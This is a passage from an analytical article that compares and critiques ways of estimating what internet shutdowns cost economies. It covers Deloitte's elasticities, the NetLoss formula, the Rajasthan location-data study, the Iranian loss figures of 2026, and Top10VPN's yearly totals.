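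$0.6 million × 9.4 × 505/6,000 = $0.47 million

Anyone applying Deloitte's averages to a real country should therefore use the loss as a percentage of daily GDP, not the dollar amount. At each group's average income, the percentages are about 2.0%, 1.5% and 0.4%. Even the adjusted figure for Ethiopia assumes that output there depended on the internet as much as it did in the three richer countries, which seems unlikely.

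### Throttling

Deloitte used a different elasticity for throttling. Rohman and Bohlin, in *Does broadband speed really matter as a driver of economic growth?*, examined 33 OECD countries from 2008 to 2010 and found that doubling broadband speed added 0.3% to growth. Deloitte assumed the effect was proportional and worked in reverse, so halving the speed for a day would cost 0.15% of that day's GDP and cutting it by 30% would cost 0.09%.

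On this assumption, slowing the internet almost to a standstill costs only 0.3% of daily GDP, even in a country where Deloitte estimates that a full shutdown costs 1.9%. Deloitte acknowledged that its throttling figures may be too low because services stop working below certain speeds (internet calls need about 300 kilobits per second). The figures are usable at most for mild slowdowns, and throttling that makes most services unusable should be priced as a shutdown.

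This estimate also depends on the choice of elasticity. In the studies Deloitte reviewed, a 10% increase in speed raised GDP by 0.03% to 0.98%, and Deloitte's figure is at the bottom of that range. With the highest elasticity, halving the speed would cost 4.9% of daily GDP, more than twice Deloitte's estimate for turning the internet off.

### How good is the mobile data estimate?

All of Deloitte's shutdown figures depend on the estimate that doubling mobile data use raises growth by 0.5 percentage points. That estimate comes from Deloitte's *What is the impact of mobile telephony on economic growth?* (2012), a report for the GSM Association, which represents mobile operators. The report used data from the equipment maker Cisco.

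People buy more mobile data as their economy grows, so growth could be causing data use instead of the other way round. Deloitte tried to separate the two effects with instruments, which are factors that predict data use but are assumed to affect the economy only through it. It used past values of its variables, which gave it 48 instruments for 56 observations.

That is a lot of instruments for so little data. *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments* explains that too many instruments can fit the data so closely that they no longer remove the reverse effect, and can also weaken the test meant to detect invalid instruments. Deloitte passed such a test with a p-value of 1.000, but a test too weak to detect invalid instruments would be expected to give the same result.

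The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from slightly below zero to about twice the estimate. Deloitte found no significant effect with its original equation. After it added a parameter that changed the shape of the curve, the effect was significant only at the 7% level, although Deloitte reported that another way of calculating the errors brought this below 5%. The 2016 shutdown figures therefore depend on an effect that might not exist, at least at the size assumed.

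### Why losing the internet may not reverse the gains

Even if the 0.5 points were exactly right, Deloitte's second step would still assume that removing the internet causes a loss equal to the gain from spreading it. The actual loss could be larger or smaller.

The internet raised output partly through slow changes, as people learned new skills and businesses reorganised. A day offline undoes very little of this, because staff keep their skills and warehouses built for online orders remain. Customers can also catch up on some of what they postponed. For a shutdown of a few hours or days, counting each day as 1/365 of a year's gain probably overstates the loss.

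But when mobile data first spread, businesses still had their older ways of working. Once a shop has stopped taking cash and an office has got rid of its paper forms, losing the internet may leave them worse off than before they had it.

The effect of doubling data use is also a poor guide to the value of having any. Someone whose data use doubles may mostly be watching more video, while someone who loses all of it also loses messages, maps and payments. Reversing a doubling would only halve data use, whereas a total cut takes it to zero. A total cut costs as much as a doubling adds only if every gigabyte is worth the same, including the first. Deloitte's data could hardly test this, because mobile data use per connection more than doubled every year on average in all 14 countries, leaving few falls to study, if any.

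The skills people retain and the activity they catch up on afterwards probably matter most in a short shutdown, while the lack of offline alternatives probably matters most in a long one. An elasticity estimated from years of growth can't show how long a shutdown must last before the lack of alternatives becomes more important.

*The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (Kathuria, 2018) estimated how much internet traffic each Indian shutdown had affected, then priced that traffic with elasticities for mobile and total internet use. This improves on national averages because it starts from what people actually lost, but it doesn't remove the problem of using elasticities of internet use to price the loss of it. The total for 2012 to 2017 was $3.04 billion over about 16,315 hours, or roughly $186,000 an hour.

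### How NetLoss works

NetLoss, which the Internet Society (2023) launched on 28 June 2023, avoids the reversal by using records of real shutdowns. Besides lost GDP, it estimates effects on unemployment and foreign investment, and the risk that a country will have a shutdown. An early estimate of the cost of a four-hour exam shutdown in Iraq was $1.6 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Tool Measures Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* (2023), whereas West's formula gives about $9.5 million for a three-hour one.

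To separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the unrest around it, the July 2025 methodology has two stages. In the first, the Internet Society predicts shutdowns from other events:

shutdown = a + b₁ × conflict + b₂ × election + b₃ × earlier shutdown

The conflict variable is the type of event recorded in a country that month, such as a battle, protest or riot. The election variable is 1 if the country held an election to the lower house of parliament that month and 0 otherwise. The earlier shutdown variable is 1 if the country had a shutdown in the previous 12 months. The model can predict either the likelihood of a shutdown or its length in days, and the cost estimate uses the length.

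The second stage relates GDP to the predicted length:

log of GDP = c + d × predicted days of shutdown + e × other factors

The other factors are inflation, education, urbanisation and the ratio of dependants to people of working age. The model also gives each country its own baseline, so permanent differences between, say, Chad and India don't count as effects of shutdowns. The output that matters is d, the change in GDP that goes with one more day of shutdown. NetLoss turns it into dollars with a final formula:

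loss = d × 100 × GDP/365 × days × type share

The methodology's example is a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021, with an assumed d of −0.0000085 and a type share of 35%:

0.0000085 × 100 × $10,194 billion/365 × 10 × 0.35 = $83 million

The GDP figure is in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for India's lower prices. At market exchange rates, India's GDP was about a third as large, so the loss would be roughly $26 million. Even the $83 million is less than one cent per Indian per day.

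### Two strange terms in the formula

The type share is the percentage of a country's shutdowns that year that were of the same type. In the example, 35% were national or regional cuts and the rest were service blocks. The share might help estimate the cost of a shutdown of unknown type. But it is unclear why it should apply to a known national cut, where it reduces the estimate from $237 million to $83 million.

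It also leads to absurd comparisons. Ten days offline in India would cost $83 million, but the same ten days would have cost $237 million if India had ordered no service blocks that year. Since 65% of shutdowns in the example were service blocks, blocking a single app for ten days would cost $154 million, nearly twice as much as turning off the whole internet. The formula counts national and regional cuts as one type and doesn't account for the area affected, so ten days offline would cost the same in one district as across India.

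The factor of 100 is also puzzling. Because the model uses the logarithm of GDP, multiplying d by 100 gives a percentage. Each extra day of shutdown is therefore associated with annual GDP that is 0.00085% lower. For India, that is about $87 million a day, or $870 million for ten days. The formula instead multiplies daily GDP by 0.00085, as if the percentage were a fraction, which gives $24 million a day before applying the type share. The Internet Society kept the formula and the example in its October 2025 edition.

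The academic paper behind the calculator, *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), also seems to contain two errors of a factor of 100. It associates a one-point rise in the likelihood of a shutdown with a 15.6-point fall in GDP per head. But its coefficient of −0.156 appears to describe the change from no chance of a shutdown to certainty, so a one-point rise would go with a fall of about 0.16%. The paper puts the cost of one more day of shutdown in India at $67.9 million in the text and $8,025 million in an appendix. The appendix seems to treat a loss of 0.003 percentage points as 0.003 (0.3%) of annual GDP, which is 100 times as much.

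### Do elections and past shutdowns affect the economy only through shutdowns?

A more serious problem is that d may not measure the effect of shutdowns at all, even with the formula corrected. NetLoss uses elections and earlier shutdowns as instruments, which is valid only if both affect GDP solely by making shutdowns more likely or longer.

Tagat and colleagues cite 1993 research that found no link between election timing and growth in OECD countries. But shutdowns mostly happen in poorer countries. In the paper's data, GDP per head averages about $7,500 where there was a shutdown and $23,300 where there was none. Where people expect a disputed election result or violence, firms may delay investment and shops may close even if the internet stays on.

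Elections also predicted shutdowns poorly. In the paper's first stage, the estimated effect of an election month was to raise the likelihood of a shutdown by half a percentage point, with a standard error more than three times as large.

That leaves earlier shutdowns, which predict later ones well. But an earlier shutdown can still be harming the economy, for example if it drove investors away. NetLoss also uses annual GDP, so if a government cuts the internet in March and again in October, both shutdowns reduce the same year's figure. The March shutdown then affects GDP directly, not only through the October one.

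A worse problem is that the model uses conflict to predict shutdowns in the first stage but omits it from the second, so the estimated cost of shutdowns can include losses from unrest. Including conflict in both stages would fix this flaw, but not the others.

Statistical tests offer limited reassurance that the instruments are valid. Tagat and colleagues used the standard test and found no significant sign that their instruments were invalid, but Kiviet and Kripfganz (2021) found that such tests may rarely reject instruments even when they are seriously invalid. In *Blunt Instruments*, Bazzi and Clemens (2009) urge researchers who study growth to check how much their results would change if the instruments affected the economy directly. The NetLoss methodology mentions diagnostic tests but gives no results from them.

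Tagat and colleagues wrote that they could provide only correlations, not causal estimates, which is more cautious than the "rigorous and precise estimate" promised in the calculator's documentation. When they added a measure of Covid cases, the link with GDP per head was no longer statistically significant. Their main model gave a loss of 15.6%, while two other methods gave losses of about 1% and 4%, with margins of error that included zero.

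### What annual GDP can reveal about a short shutdown

Even with perfect instruments, a short shutdown would be hard to see in annual GDP. One day is 0.27% of a year, so if a national shutdown destroyed 2% of a day's output, about what Deloitte estimated for a well-connected country, annual GDP would fall by 0.005%. Ten such days would reduce it by 0.05%. Statistical offices often revise annual growth by more than that, and a poor harvest or a change in the oil price could easily hide a loss of that size.

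The paper's main regression has 312,675 observations but at most 368 different GDP figures, because each observation is a recorded conflict event paired with that year's national GDP, and the data cover 92 countries over four years. The regression is therefore less able to detect a small effect than the number of observations suggests. Tagat and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations from the same country, but this cannot add information about output during a particular week.

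Local shutdowns are even harder to price. Six months before NetLoss launched, Tagat (2022) warned in *Measuring the Impact of Internet Shutdowns Using Real-Time Data* that GDP might be too coarse to show the effect of a shutdown in one city or region, or of a block on one service.

With so little signal in the data, estimates may well shift when the inputs change. The Internet Society (2025) switched to a different source of election data in July 2025 and said that this would have altered some of the values from its NetLoss calculator. In June 2026 the Internet Society (2026) reported that NetLoss was giving much lower results than expected, including $1 million a day for Iran, compared with $30 million to $40 million in the media. It removed the calculator from its main navigation, stopped showing automatic estimates on its country and shutdown pages, and advised caution while it looked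 for the cause.

The type share and the factor of 100 both lower estimates, and together they reduce the estimated loss in the Indian example about tenfold. They may partly explain why the Iranian figure is so low. But both were already in the formula in 2025, so they are unlikely to fully explain a recent drop.

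## Measuring what was lost after the event

NetLoss estimates a shutdown's effect on annual national GDP, where a few days offline barely register. Researchers can instead study what people and businesses did in the affected area during the shutdown. They rarely have output figures that detailed, so they use substitutes such as phone locations, company accounts, surveys and card payments.

### Twelve hours offline in Rajasthan

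*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2025) studied a shutdown in the Indian state of Rajasthan on Sunday 26 September 2021. Officials cut mobile internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to stop cheating in an exam for teachers. Most people had no other connection, since only 3.74% of India's internet subscribers had a wired line in 2022.

The data came from Veraset, a company that collects phone locations from apps. During those 12 hours on the four Sundays of that month, it recorded 126 million location signals from 3.8 million phones in and around Rajasthan. Phones kept finding their location by satellite during the cut, and some apps stored the locations and sent them later, so the data still included about a quarter of the usual signals.

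The estimate took four steps:

1. Divide the area into five-kilometre squares. For each square, divide the number of signals during the shutdown by the average for the same hours on the three previous Sundays.
2. List about 108,000 shops and other commercial and industrial sites, and count a signal as economic activity if it came from within 150 metres of one.
3. For larger areas, about 40 kilometres across, calculate the share of signals that came from near a business, and compare it with the three previous Sundays.
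4. Fit a map to the results that can change suddenly at an edge, and measure the size of the jump there.

The fourth step was necessary because nobody knew exactly where the cut ended. Some districts had cut service without notice, and mobile networks do not follow district borders. The method chooses the map that minimises this sum:

λ × error + roughness + ν × length of the edges

The error is the gap between the map and the data, and the roughness is how much the map varies away from the edges. The last term adds a penalty for each edge, so the map includes an edge only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. An automatic procedure sets the two weights, λ and ν.

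The detected edges mostly followed the state border, apart from a pocket in the northwest where phones had stayed connected. Economic activity, as measured by movement, was about 35% lower in the east of the cut area and 60% lower in the west, where the data were sparse and the estimate is less reliable. Outside the cut area, it was up to 5% higher than on the earlier Sundays. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke multiplied the 35% by 0.7, the lowest correlation between movement and GDP in the studies they cite, and concluded that economic activity had fallen by 25%.

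### Can phone signals measure lost output?

Multiplying by 0.7 is hard to justify, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one changes when the other does. Suppose GDP fell by exactly 0.1% whenever visits to businesses fell by 1%. The correlation would be 1, so this method would turn a 35% fall in visits into a 35% fall in GDP, when GDP would have fallen by only 3.5%. The 25% is better read as a rough guess than as a measured loss of GDP.

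The 35% is also uncertain, because the shutdown cut off many of the phone signals used to measure it. The share of signals near businesses would stay the same if signals from shops and homes disappeared at the same rate, but they may not have. WHDH's *Internet goes dark for millions* reports that several districts kept broadband running, so phones on home Wi-Fi there could still send signals. If those phones normally sent 3.74% of all signals, they would make up about 15% of the quarter that survived. The share near businesses could then fall somewhat even if nobody changed their plans, though probably not by 35%.

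"Near a business" is also a broad category. About 68 million of the 126 million signals came from within 150 metres of a business, and many of those were presumably from people at home on busy streets.

The exam itself may also have caused some of the fall. The Pioneer's *Bus stands in all 33 districts of Rajasthan see heavy rush* (2021) reports that 1.65 million candidates had enrolled, that the state offered them free bus travel, and that the railway ran 26 special trains. Candidates were only about 2% of the population, so their journeys alone can't explain much of the fall.

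Closed shops might explain more. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke cite a report that 80,000 shops in Jaipur, the state capital, closed that day, which they attribute to the loss of mobile payments. But according to AglaSem's *REET 2021 special transport, medical facilities and more* (2021), the city's top official had asked traders to keep markets closed because so many candidates were coming.

Comparing two sides of an edge normally removes influences that both sides share, such as the weather or a national holiday. But the exam's effects also stopped at Rajasthan's border, so the comparison doesn't remove them. The northwestern pocket would be a better comparison, because people there lived in the exam state but still had the internet, but it lies in the part of the map with the least reliable data.

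Gunsilius and Van Dijcke ran several checks:

- **Crossing the border.** People might have left the state to get online. In a 40-kilometre band inside the border, 2.66% of phones crossed it during the shutdown, compared with 3.57% in the same hours the month before. This is some reassurance, although a phone that sends fewer signals is also less likely to show up on both sides.
- **Who is in the data.** The signals came from more than 1,000 apps, and in one poll two thirds of Android users had background location switched on. Apps that collect locations in the background should not depend much on how people use their phones during a cut.
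- **The edge-finding method.** With 10,000 simulated data points, it estimated medium and large jumps to within 2% but overestimated small ones by 18%.

These checks make it more likely that the measured drop in signals near businesses was real. They don't show how much output fell, or how much of the drop the exam caused.

The study also reports that neither phone signals nor economic activity rebounded the next day, which would suggest that people did not make up for what they had missed. But the maps offered as evidence show all phone signals together, not those near businesses separately. People could also have taken longer than a day to catch up, or done so online, where location data would not show it. Some districts had announced the cut in advance, so people could have shopped beforehand, on Saturday.

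Even if the 25% figure were exact, it would describe only one Sunday. A weekday cut would stop more office work, and a longer one would give people time to switch to cash or find another connection. The length also varied within the state. In Jaipur district, which has more than 6.6 million people, the cut ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so the 12-hour window includes three hours when the connection there was normal.

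### Company accounts, surveys and chambers of commerce

Telecoms operators know their normal daily revenue, so they can estimate their own losses fairly precisely, but their customers lose far more. A long shutdown began in Kashmir in August 2019, when India's government revoked the region's autonomy. The local chamber of commerce put telecoms companies' losses at $480,000 to $600,000 a day, according to the Internet Society's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy*. The same article reports that the shutdown left 500,000 people unemployed. The operators' losses equal about a dollar a day for each of those people, far less than most of them would have earned.

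The unemployment figure has the opposite problem, because the authorities also restricted movement in Kashmir, and many people would have been unable to work even with a good connection. Chambers of commerce can collect reports of losses quickly because they know their members, but members may not be able to tell which lost sales the shutdown caused, and they may exaggerate if they hope for compensation. Informal traders are often not members.

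Surveys also can't easily separate a shutdown's effects from those of other events. Femena's *از جنگ تا اعتراضات* (2026), a Persian-language report by a women's rights group, covers Iran's near-total shutdown during the 12-day war of June 2025. It reports that more than 40% of companies lost between a quarter and half of their revenue, and nearly half lost more. Companies were also operating under bombardment, so the shutdown may not have caused all of these losses.

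An Internet Society study of startups found that those in countries with a shutdown that year reported about a tenth of the revenue of those elsewhere. Few startups could lose 90% of a year's revenue to a typical shutdown, so most of the gap must reflect other differences between the countries. The researchers warn that the figures do not show causation.

Some studies cited as evidence of observed losses are mostly calculations. For example, Kathuria's $3.04 billion estimate for India, published by the think tank ICRIER, is based on elasticities rather than businesses' records. It is also hard to infer the cost of an individual shutdown from such a total. IndiaSpend's *Internet Shutdowns Over 6 Years Cost India 1.2 Times Budget For Swachh Bharat* puts the cost of mobile-only shutdowns at $2.37 billion over 12,615 hours, or about $188,000 an hour. Shutdowns of both mobile and fixed connections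 cost $678 million over 3,700 hours, or about $183,000 an hour. Cutting both should cost at least as much as cutting only mobile service in the same place, so the two types probably hit areas of different sizes or incomes.

### Night lights and better comparisons

Satellite images of lights at night are available even where official statistics are poor. *The Price of Disruption* (Tagat and Sallick, 2024) uses them alongside public data on GDP, trade, industrial turnover and employment to study Senegal's 2023 shutdowns. Lights are most useful for long shutdowns that close factories or drive people away. They would show little of the effect of a daytime shutdown like Rajasthan's, so Gunsilius and Van Dijcke rejected them. The two researchers also considered payments data, but few Indians used credit cards and data from the main mobile payment systems were not for sale.

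Choosing better comparison areas may improve estimates of the losses more than collecting a new kind of data. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a study of more than 500 Indian shutdowns between 2012 and 2022, uses subdistricts where officials had intended to block the internet. These subdistricts probably had similar unrest, so they are a fairer comparison than peaceful ones. The study measures protests and riots, but economists could use the same approach for sales or payments.

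### Iran in 2026: tracing the daily figures

Press reports on Iran's 2026 shutdowns often repeat the same few figures for the daily cost: $37.4 million from COST, $30 million to $40 million in direct losses, and up to $80 million once indirect losses are included.

Simon Migliano, a researcher at the VPN review site Top10VPN, told Fox News that he had calculated the COST figure with the tool. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* attributes a figure of more than $37 million to NetBlocks itself. The two figures are almost certainly the same estimate, so neither is independent support for the other.

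The other figures come from Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, who gave them at a meeting on 12 April. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) quotes his remarks in full. Kolahi attributed the direct figure to unnamed "estimates" and said that indirect losses were "the same amount", so the $80 million is $40 million doubled. IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* and Rudaw report the $80 million as indirect losses alone, which would raise the total to as much as $120 million.

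Kolahi may have been repeating an official number. On 26 January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the loss at 5 trillion tomans a day including side effects, and at 500 billion for the "core" of the digital economy. ASL19 converts the 5 trillion to about $38 million at the official exchange rate, or $32 million at the market rate. It found no details of how the ministry calculated the loss.

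ASL19 also reports that Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site, multiplied Iran's daily GDP of $1,016 million by a digital economy share of 4% to get $40.6 million. Factnameh noted that this was consistent with the minister's and Kolahi's figures. This calculation is West's method without the multiplier, and COST is based on the same idea. The figures agree because they rely on similar inputs, so their agreement isn't evidence that anyone observed a loss of $40 million.

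Estimates from the technology industry were lower, at least at first. *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily* (Şanlı, 2026) reports that in January the head of the Iran Computer Engineers Organization put direct losses at more than $20 million a day. About 50 days into the second cut, Abbas Ashtiani of the ICT Guild Organization put losses, including indirect ones, at $10 million to $15 million a day in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. Ashtiani's later estimate, in Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran's digital economy to brink*, was $30 million to $35 million a day. In both reports, the estimate covers the same kinds of loss, and neither explains why it more than doubled.

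The lowest figures come from a ministry report, described in Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*. The report puts businesses' lost revenue at 20 trillion tomans ($111 million) over 238 hours in January, or about $11 million a day. During the war that began on 28 February, digital businesses lost an average of $2.2 million a day.

| Estimate | Loss per day | What it covers |
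|---|---|---|
| Migliano, using COST | $37.4m | Modelled loss of GDP |
| Factnameh | $40.6m | All output of the digital economy |
| Hashemi, wider figure | $32–38m | Digital economy and side effects |
| Hashemi, core figure | $3.2–3.8m | Core of the digital economy |
| Kolahi, direct | $30–40m | Direct losses |
| Kolahi, total | $70–80m | Direct and indirect losses |
| Computer engineers' organisation | Over $20m | Direct losses, mainly in digital and IT sectors |
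| Ashtiani, earlier | $10–15m | Direct, indirect and opportunity losses |
| Ashtiani, later | $30–35m | Direct, indirect and opportunity losses |
| Ministry report, January | About $11m | Businesses' lost revenue |
| Ministry report, war | $2.2m | Digital businesses' lost revenue |

Several other published figures are probably repeats. In Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy minister, put the loss at 2 trillion tomans ($14.1 million) a day. The ministry's January total also works out at 2 trillion tomans a day, but its dollar figure differs because it uses a different exchange rate. The news site KhabarOnline put the loss over two months at 300 trillion tomans ($1.71 billion), which is exactly 60 days at Hashemi's 5 trillion. Comparing estimates for Iran in tomans first helps avoid counting the same estimate more than once.

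The ministry's revenue figures seem the closest to an observed loss, although the report doesn't explain how officials collected them. They leave out traditional shops and many people who sell through foreign apps, so they understate the loss to the whole economy. Chitsaz argued publicly against cutting the internet, which gave the ministry a reason to report high losses. It also had a reason to report low ones, because the report credits improvements to the domestic network for the lower wartime losses.

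That explanation is plausible. According to the report, electronic banking, messaging, transport and health services kept running inside Iran during the war, and many large businesses had moved their databases to domestic data centres after January. A method that assumes all digital output stops would not account for this. Even for the 238 hours in January, COST's hourly figure gives a loss of about $371 million, more than three times the revenue the ministry counted.

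### What the card payments show

Card payments come closer to measuring the whole economy, because ordinary shops use them too. Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026) reports data from Shaparak, the network that oversees electronic payments in Iran. Iranians made 12.66 billion transactions over the winter, compared with about 13.4 billion expected from past growth. The article values the gap at 458 trillion tomans ($3.48 billion). A more cautious estimate of 148 trillion tomans ($1.13 billion) seems to be based on only 246 million missing transactions.

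These estimates come to about $85 million and $28 million a day over the 41 days of disruption. Both assume that each missing transaction was worth about 600,000 tomans, and both measure spending rather than output. If a customer doesn't buy an imported phone, the shop loses its margin, but Iran's GDP doesn't fall by the full price. Some of the missing card payments were probably made in cash instead.

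The expected figure of 13.4 billion is even less reliable. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued had the internet stayed on, but that winter also brought mass protests, the start of a war and inflation of nearly 50%. The article attributes the whole shortfall to the shutdown, even though banking services inside Iran mostly kept working. The claim that online payments halved in the first two weeks of the 2022 protests has a similar problem, because people were also on the streets or staying at home, which could have reduced payments too.

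### Separating the shutdown from the war

Iranian officials tried to separate bomb damage from lost revenue by listing them under different headings. The ministry report gives $283 million for physical damage to communications and technology infrastructure and $91 million for lost revenue, or $374 million in total. Chitsaz put direct war damage, excluding the shutdown, at $335 million, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts '$335m direct damage' on IT sector*. In June, Iran Daily's *War-inflicted communication infrastructure losses hit $386m* reported that Hashemi had put infrastructure damage at $386 million. This figure probably includes lost revenue, because it is so close to the ministry's earlier total.

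Even with perfect bookkeeping, the revenue figures would combine losses from the shutdown with losses from the war. An online shop whose customers have fled Tehran loses sales whether or not its website works. To estimate what the shutdown cost the shop, an analyst has to estimate what it would have sold during the war with the internet on.

The comparison used in Rajasthan can't be made in Iran, because Iran's cuts were national. Comparing customers of different internet providers would not help much either, because almost nobody kept a normal connection. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that in January the number of visible devices fell by 98.7% at the state telecoms company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks.

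Some businesses regained access before the general public, and in April the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards could register for it. Comparing the change in sales at reconnected firms with the change at firms still waiting for access would remove much of the war's effect, since the war affected both groups. The two groups would have to be similar in size and trade, because firms that officials choose to reconnect are unlikely to be typical.

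Researchers can also compare losses at different times. The ceasefire began on 8 April, but the second cut lasted until 26 May, so the bombing explains less of the losses in the last seven weeks than of those in March. Sales after the internet returned are even more useful evidence. If online sales rose sharply within days of 26 May while sales that don't need the internet stayed flat, the restored connection probably caused most of the rise.

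This method would still miss losses that continued after the internet came back. In OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), a gamer and influencer in Isfahan described losing much of an audience built over years, and said that other content producers had changed jobs or sold their equipment. Delayed purchases made after 26 May could also make the jump bigger than the daily loss.

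Card payments would be a usable measure for only about two and a half weeks after internet access returned. On 13 June, customers of several banks began to report failed transactions (Azadi, 2026, *Two-week banking disruption leaves Iranians struggling to access money*). The disruption lasted more than two weeks, so a fall in payments during that time is weak evidence about the internet's effect.

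## Comparing the estimates and deciding what each can support

The figures for Iran differed partly because they covered different weeks and different kinds of loss. Estimating the cost of a single event with every method leaves only the differences that come from the methods. The Internet Society's example for NetLoss, a ten-day national shutdown in India in 2021, works well for this. India's GDP that year was about $3.17 trillion, so ten days of output came to $86.8 billion.

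| Method | Calculation | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss | 0.0000085 × 100 × $10,194bn/365 × 10 × 0.35 | $83m |
| Deloitte, low-connectivity example | $86.8bn × 0.4% | $350m |
| Deloitte, medium-connectivity example | $86.8bn × 1% | $870m |
| West | $86.8bn × 5.6% × 2.54 | $12.4bn |
| Rajasthan's fall, extended to all of India | $86.8bn × 25% | $21.7bn |

The highest estimate is about 260 times the lowest.

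The gap between NetLoss and Deloitte comes mostly from how the NetLoss formula is written. Without the type share and the misplaced factor of 100, the Internet Society's coefficient implies that a ten-day shutdown loses 0.0085% of annual GDP. At market exchange rates that is about $270 million, not far below Deloitte's lower figure. But the Internet Society chose the coefficient only as an illustration, so the similarity doesn't confirm either estimate.

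Deloitte and West differ over how much economic activity a shutdown stops. Deloitte's growth statistics imply a loss of 0.4% to 1% of output, while West counted India's whole digital economy, 5.6% of output, as lost and then applied the multiplier. Without the multiplier, West's estimate would be $4.9 billion.

The digital share can change the result more than the multiplier can. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke mention that India's digital economy was about 22% of GDP in 2019. In West's formula, that share would give a loss of $48.5 billion, or 56% of India's GDP over ten days. Someone looking for a more recent share could use the 22% without noticing that it covers a much broader set of activities than West's 5.6%.

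The two methods give closer estimates for rich countries. West estimated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion. Deloitte's rate for its high-connectivity example, 1.9% of daily GDP, gives about $6.7 billion, so West's figure is about eight times Deloitte's. For India, it is 14 to 36 times Deloitte's.

The Rajasthan figure is higher still because it covers visits to all businesses, including those that do nothing online. Extending it to all of India is unsound because it assumes that a fall in visits on one Sunday, during a huge exam, would continue for ten days in every state, with nobody adapting. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke contrast their 25% with earlier estimates of around 16.4%, and suggest that the earlier estimates left out non-digital businesses and used an outdated multiplier. They may be right about the businesses, but 25% is not a measured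 fall in GDP, so it can't show that West's figure is too low.

A rough range of $300 million to $5 billion seems the easiest to defend. The lower end is near Deloitte's low figure and the corrected NetLoss calculation, and the upper end is West's direct loss without the multiplier. This is a judgement about which assumptions are least bad, and the real loss could lie outside the range.

### Top10VPN's yearly totals

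The best-known global totals come from Top10VPN, which has used COST to estimate the cost of each year's major shutdowns since 2019. The table shows the series from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*.

| Year | Total cost | Hours | Costliest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.07bn | 19,207 | Iraq, $2.3bn |
| 2020 | $4.01bn | 27,165 | India, $2.8bn |
| 2021 | $5.62bn | 34,595 | Myanmar, $2.8bn |
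| 2022 | $24.61bn | 46,788 | Russia, $21.59bn |
| 2023 | $9.13bn | 58,807 | Russia, $4.02bn |
| 2024 | $7.69bn | 70,451 | Pakistan, $1.62bn |
| 2025 | $19.7bn | 120,095 | Russia, $11.9bn |

Shutdown hours rise every year, but their total cost does not always rise, mainly because an hour costs far more in a large economy. Russia accounted for 88% of the total cost in 2022 and 60% in 2025. The rest of the world lost about $3.0 billion in 2022, $5.1 billion in 2023 and $7.8 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure nearly equals the worldwide total for 2024, so Russia accounts for nearly all of the 156% increase that Top10VPN reports for 2025.

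Russia's 2022 figure comes largely from its blocks on Facebook, Instagram and X, which began soon after the invasion of Ukraine. *Russia’s social media shutdown is expensive* (Daniel, 2022) puts their cost by mid-March at $861 million. The blocks stayed in force, and the cost kept growing at the same daily rate.

The fall in 2023 is mostly due to a new counting rule. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost Over $9 Billion in 2023* stopped counting service blocks after 365 days, on the grounds that people will have moved to other platforms by then. It therefore counted only 1,353 hours of Russia's blocks in 2023, at a cost of $4.02 billion, or about $71 million a day. At that rate, a full year would have cost $26 billion and raised the world total from $9.13 billion to about $31 billion.

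Top10VPN is right that a block costs less as people switch to alternatives. But its rule counts the full daily cost on day 365 and nothing on day 366, and people don't all switch on the same day. If the daily cost had instead fallen steadily to zero over the year, Russia's total for 2022 would have been about $13 billion.

Top10VPN also doesn't seem to have applied the rule consistently. The same report lists 8,760 hours of social media blocking in Myanmar, which is every hour of 2023, although Myanmar had blocked X since 2021.

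The 2023 report also added TikTok, Telegram, Signal, Clubhouse and Zoom to the platforms it counts. The total duration of shutdowns rose 26% from 2022 with these platforms included, but fell 7% without them. Top10VPN warned that the changes made comparisons with earlier years difficult.

Top10VPN has also revised older figures. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* reports 88,788 hours of shutdowns for 2024, but Top10VPN now gives 70,451, with the cost unchanged. Top10VPN reports a 70% rise in hours for 2025, which would be 35% if measured from the older figure.

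### Overlapping hours and a slowed-down web

Top10VPN counts overlapping restrictions separately, so two regions offline for the same 24 hours count as 48 hours of disruption. A country's total for a year can therefore exceed 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. This inflates the hours but needn't inflate the estimated cost, provided each region's cost is based only on its own share of the economy.

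Overlapping restrictions inflate the estimated cost when they affect the same people. If a region has no internet at all, a national block of X causes no further loss there, but adding separate calculations for the two restrictions counts the region twice. Top10VPN also counts a mobile blackout and a social media block on broadband separately when they happen at the same time, so someone who normally uses both connections could be counted twice.

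The largest judgement in the 2025 total was how to cost what Top10VPN calls the "16 KB Curtain". Russia let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from sites hosted by Cloudflare, an American company that serves much of the web, and from some other Western sites. That is too little to load most modern pages, although the connection still works. COST has no category for this, so Top10VPN treated it as a platform outage instead of an internet blackout and estimated the cost at $3.73 billion, which it describes as a "high-level approximation".

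This restriction makes up 31% of Russia's cost and 19% of the world's. At West's original rates for Russia, a day without the internet costs about 12 times as much as a day of service blocking (2.8% of GDP against 0.23%). At that ratio, treating the restriction as a blackout would raise its cost to about $45 billion, more than double the published total for all shutdowns worldwide.

### Charging for each blocked app

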